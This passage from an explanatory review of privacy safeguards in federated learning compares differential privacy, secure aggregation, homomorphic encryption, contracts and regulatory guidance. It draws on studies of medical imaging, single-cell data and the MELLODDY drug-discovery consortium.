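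Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage in experiments with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 participants, using the handwritten digits of MNIST and the object photos of CIFAR-10. The leakage was roughly inversely proportional to the number of participants and grew in proportion to the number of rounds. With more than 20 participants who each trained on all their images, one round leaked less than 0.1% of the information in a participant's dataset. On CIFAR-10 each participant held 1,000 images, so 0.1% is as much information as one image contains. Whether a leak of that size exposes an image depends on whether it is concentrated in one record or spread over all of them.

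*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) objects that the earlier result relies on mutual information, which measures average leakage and gives no guarantee for the worst case. Suppose only one of the five banks handles payments to casinos, and the model has a parameter that only such payments change. The other four banks' updates are zero at that parameter, so they don't hide the fifth bank's value at all. If banks join because their data differ, the model is likely to have such parameters.

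How much an update leaks also depends on how many people's data is behind it. In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026) looked for shared patterns of gene activity in blood cells from 261 people, 162 of whom had lupus. Each simulated hospital sent a summary of the main patterns in its own data. The attacker had a person's gene profile and checked how closely the patterns could reproduce it, since patterns fit the people they came from better than they fit other people.

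The membership attack reached an AUC of 0.91 with access to each hospital's own summary, and 0.61 with only the merged summary, which is all that secure aggregation would reveal. For a single hospital's summary, the AUC rose from 0.61 with 130 patients to 0.98 with 20. Each test used about half of the 261 people as members, so the merged summary leaked about as much as a summary from one hospital with the same number of patients would. Secure aggregation helped by combining each person's data with that of more people, which makes a big difference for a small hospital. Faes and colleagues simulated the cryptography and tried only one membership attack, so 0.61 is not an upper limit.

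They also used the merged patterns to predict people's ancestry (AUC 0.81) and sex (AUC 0.65). They see this as a further reason to add differential privacy. However, noise would probably not prevent such predictions, because the link between ancestry and gene activity would also hold for people who never took part.

### Whether a very large ε stops real attacks

Some groups would lose too much accuracy from the noise needed for a small ε, but could add a little noise with almost no loss. In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) tested whether a little noise gives any protection. They trained models on three medical datasets with record-level protection and tried to reconstruct the images.

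The attacker was unusually powerful, a malicious server that chose the model's architecture and made each participant train on one image at a time. This allows exact reconstruction by the division described above. The attack recovered every image when no noise was added but none with noise, even at ε = 10⁹ or, on the largest dataset, 10¹².

| Dataset | Score without noise | Score at ε ≥ 10⁹ | Score at ε = 8 | Highest possible share reconstructed at ε = 8 |
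|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million scans, 165 classes | 71.8 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 0.04% |
| 10,000 images of skin lesions | 51.7 | 52.0 | 37.5 | 1.2% |
| 131 CT scans, outlining the liver | 91.6 | 91.2 | 74.7 | 18% |

The first two scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where guessing gives 0 and perfect predictions give 100. The third is a Dice score. The last column is a mathematical limit on the success of an attacker who already has the image and only needs to match it to the model. At ε = 10⁹ that limit is 100%, so the formal guarantee gives no protection there, even though the actual attack failed.

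A rough calculation explains the gap between the limit and the attack. Clipping limits the gradient of one image to a length of C. If the image has 100,000 pixel values, each contributes about C/316 to that length. At ε = 10⁹, the skin images needed a noise multiplier of only 0.02, but that noise is still about six times as large as the signal for one pixel. An attacker who already has the image knows the direction of its gradient. Along that direction the signal is C and the noise is 0.02C, so a membership test would almost always succeed.

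The same calculation suggests that the result does not carry over to payments. In a row with 20 columns of similar size, each column contributes about C/4.5. A noise multiplier of 0.02 would distort each value by about 9%, so the attacker could read most of the row. With a multiplier of 0.5, roughly what ε = 10 required in the fraud simulation, the noise would be about twice the signal. A group with tabular data should therefore not rely on an ε in the billions because it worked for scans.

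Ziller and colleagues argue that membership inference has little practical relevance because the attacker must already have the record. This is reasonable for scans, which outsiders can't guess, but not for drug companies, because a rival can draw any chemical structure and test whether another company used it in training.

More generally, one attack's failure doesn't show that stronger attacks would fail. An attacker who obtained the same image's gradient 40 times could reduce the noise to the size of the signal by averaging, and knowing what scans usually look like would help further. Attacks also improve. Kanpak and colleagues cite a recent membership attack that uses only a model's predicted labels and identifies 6.7% of training records at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The best earlier attack of this type identified 0.3%.

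Ziller and colleagues accept this objection. They warn readers not to treat their results as permission for arbitrarily large values of ε, and recommend such values only when the alternative is no noise. At ε = 10¹⁵, their own attack closely recovered 39% of the liver scans. A very large ε is best seen as an extra defence for images that reduces accuracy only slightly, and a group should describe it by the attacks it has withstood instead of presenting it as a privacy guarantee.

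### What the substitutes protect

Most groups that leave out the noise rely on other safeguards, which protect against different people.

| Safeguard | What it hides | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Each update, from the aggregator | The sum and the finished model |
| Homomorphic encryption | The updates and, if nobody decrypts it, the model | The model's answers |
| Trusted hardware | The updates, from whoever runs the computer | Whatever the hardware releases |
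| Restricted access | The model's parameters, from outsiders | The model's answers, and everything members receive |
| Contracts | Nothing | Everything the parties receive, though misuse has legal consequences |

Secure aggregation does not reduce accuracy. It protects well against a curious aggregator, but much less well against other members of a small group. It also hides less if membership changes. If a company skips one round, the others can compare the sums with and without its update and attribute much of the difference to that company.

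Elkordy and colleagues note that designers of trusted-hardware systems aim for the same guarantee as secure aggregation. The sum the hardware outputs therefore leaks just as much as the sum from secure aggregation.

Restricting access to the model protects against outsiders. According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, membership attacks often query a model for its confidence scores. Returning only the predicted label makes these attacks harder. Kanpak and colleagues explain that with full scores, an attacker can recover a linear final layer in about as many queries as the layer has inputs. Researchers have extracted the final layer of a commercial language model this way for a few tens of dollars. But in ordinary federated training every member has a full copy of the model, so access limits don't protect members from each other.

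### Keeping the shared model encrypted

Homomorphic encryption can close the gap between members, because a group can use the shared model without anyone ever holding it unencrypted. HE-OFT, the system of Kanpak and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Each organisation fine-tunes a public model on its own data, including a new final layer.
2. It encrypts the change to that final layer, weighted by how many examples of each class it has, and sends it once.
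3. The server combines the encrypted changes into a shared final layer, which stays encrypted.
4. To classify a new case, an organisation runs the public part of the model itself, encrypts the result and sends it to the server.
5. The server applies the shared layer under encryption. The organisations jointly convert the answer so that only the one that asked can read it.

Since no member sees the combined layer, none can subtract its own contribution, even in a group of two. The class totals also stay encrypted. Otherwise, all members but one could subtract their own counts and learn the last member's share of each class, which for a bank would be its fraud rate.

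On five text and image tasks, HE-OFT was 61 to 79% accurate, compared with 20 to 48% for an organisation training alone. It reached 85 to 96% of the accuracy of a model the group trains together and releases to every member. Encryption without noise can therefore also reduce accuracy, here partly because the organisations combine their work only once and share only the final layer.

The larger drawback is speed, because one answer takes 56 to 255 seconds on a graphics processor. A bank that checks a million payments a day would need about 650 to 3,000 processors running constantly, though a model with only two classes would probably be near the lower end. In the version Kanpak and colleagues built, every organisation must also help with every answer, so the service stops if one goes offline.

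Even when a model returns only labels, three to five answers per parameter are enough to build a copy of its final layer that agrees with the original in about 90% of cases. For a two-class layer with 768 inputs, that is fewer than 8,000 answers, which a bank checking a million payments a day would receive in about 11 minutes. A query cap low enough to prevent copying would also prevent normal use.

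The server must also follow the protocol, because a dishonest one could ask the organisations to decrypt part of the model instead of an answer, and they couldn't tell the difference. The tested version also adds less masking noise during decryption than its security proof requires, and Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this through repeated queries to recover the secret key. HE-OFT shows that a small group can keep its shared model secret from all its members, but it is not ready for a bank's payment system.

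### Why ten drug companies left out the noise

MELLODDY was a European project in which ten drug companies trained a shared model from 2019 to 2022. The model predicted how small molecules behave in laboratory tests. The companies contributed results for about 20 million compounds from more than 40,000 tests. They treated the compounds as trade secrets because patents did not yet cover most of them.

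Oldenhof and colleagues, who built the platform, considered differential privacy but rejected it because of "unacceptable accuracy degradation". They give no figures for the loss, but even a small one could have cancelled the gain from joint training. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, joint training closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score in classification and 2% in predicting numerical values. The companies' own classification models already scored 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1. For a model that scores 0.70, closing 4% of the gap raises the score to 0.712, so noise that lowered the score by 0.012 would have removed the whole benefit.

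The companies used three other safeguards:

- They shared only the lower layers of the model. Each company kept its own final layers, which contained its specific prediction tasks.
- Secure aggregation hid each company's gradients from the server and the other companies. MELLODDY also used a secret known only to the companies to hide the combined model and gradients from the server.
- They audited the software that the server and the companies ran. Oldenhof and colleagues argue that this left little risk of active sabotage, because a company that corrupted the training would mostly harm its own model.

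These safeguards don't stop a company from discovering that someone in the group has used a certain compound, but they make it hard to tell which company it was. MELLODDY calls this its main privacy objective. In a group of ten, an attacking member has nine other companies to consider. In a group of three it would have two, and in a group of two it would know which company used the compound. The approach therefore suits ten companies much better than a handful, though even among ten, a company known for working on a certain disease may be easy to guess.

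Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, describes two newer projects that continue this work. In the FAITE pilot, five drug companies train models on data about antibodies and other biological drugs. In TuneLab, Eli Lilly lets other companies use its models in return for training on their data. More than 600 companies applied, and Lilly had admitted about 50 by April 2026 after interviewing applicants about the quality of their science. Amsen explains how these projects select partners and agree on data standards, but doesn't say whether they add noise.

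Amsen also quotes a former AstraZeneca scientist, who said that companies that put a lot of data into MELLODDY "didn't get much out". The largest companies thus exposed the most data and benefited least, so an accuracy loss that a small company would accept could make a large one leave.

Small medical groups may have no workable level of noise. Faes and colleagues explain that protecting each person in their gene study would take about as many people as there are numbers in a pattern, which was 16,500. Typical studies have around a hundred people. Their private training failed to recover the pattern at any meaningful ε. They expect differential privacy to become realistic only with a thousand people or more, and rely on secure aggregation until then.

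### Contracts and a trusted coordinator

Kuo and colleagues interviewed practitioners between May and September 2025. These practitioners worked under contracts that covered the training procedure, the data each party had to supply, access to the model and penalties for violations. In every deployed project, a trusted party also coordinated the work, usually the organisation leading the group and sometimes the company that supplied the software.

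Some interviewees were working on differential privacy or homomorphic encryption, while others said their projects didn't need such techniques. Two software suppliers considered homomorphic encryption too expensive for training. One researcher said that testing different values of ε and clipping lengths would increase confidence in a system, so there is some interest in adding noise, even though current projects don't use it.

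A trusted coordinator makes some technical safeguards harder to set up. One interviewee's external partners "really didn't want to have to talk to other clients" and wanted to talk only to the coordinator. Secure aggregation needs pairwise keys, which somebody has to arrange even if the members never meet. Without these keys, the coordinator sees each update separately. Membership inference was over 90% accurate for the drug companies in that situation.

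As Kuo and colleagues point out, contracts don't defend against attacks, but they give the victim a legal way to retaliate. Legal action works best against misuse that others can detect, such as selling the model or using it for a forbidden purpose. It works poorly against inference, because a company can use its own computers to analyse the updates it receives, leaving no trace elsewhere. A contract also doesn't bind a hacker who steals the updates.

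Still, contracts may be enough when the parties have little reason to attack each other. Hospitals that study a rare disease together gain little from learning each other's patient mix, while rival banks could profit from learning each other's fraud rates. The interviews describe what 21 people with experience of such projects do, but they don't measure how often relying on contracts fails. Leaks through inference would be hard to notice, so the absence of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety.

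### What regulators ask for

In the European Union, the legal question is whether the finished model still counts as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed it in December 2024. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it has to meet two conditions:

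- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or not, is also insignificant.

Both conditions take into account all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities judge each case separately and look at the developer's documentation, which can include evidence that the model resists current attacks. The opinion lists methods that developers may use but requires none.

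Differential privacy at a small ε would be strong evidence for both conditions. Failed attacks would also help if the group tried the best available ones, but it would have to repeat them as attacks improve. Secure aggregation and trusted hardware contribute little here, because they protect the updates during training and the conditions concern the finished model. Restricting access could help against outsiders by limiting their queries.

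If the model is not anonymous, the group can still use it, but EU data protection law applies to the model as well as to the original records. This matters in federated training because every member receives a copy of the model. An organisation that uses a model trained by others should check whether they processed personal data unlawfully to develop it, and should check more thoroughly when the risks are higher. The anonymity test covers only personal data, so a model that passes could still reveal a bank's fraud rate to its competitors. Companies have to protect such secrets themselves.

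The most detailed official US guidance on noise is a publication by Near and colleagues for the standards institute NIST, finalised in March 2025. It explains which factors determine how much protection a differential privacy guarantee gives, and describes common mistakes in implementing the mathematics. It sets no legal limit on ε. The guidelines are meant to help organisations judge promises about privacy. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person in the data.
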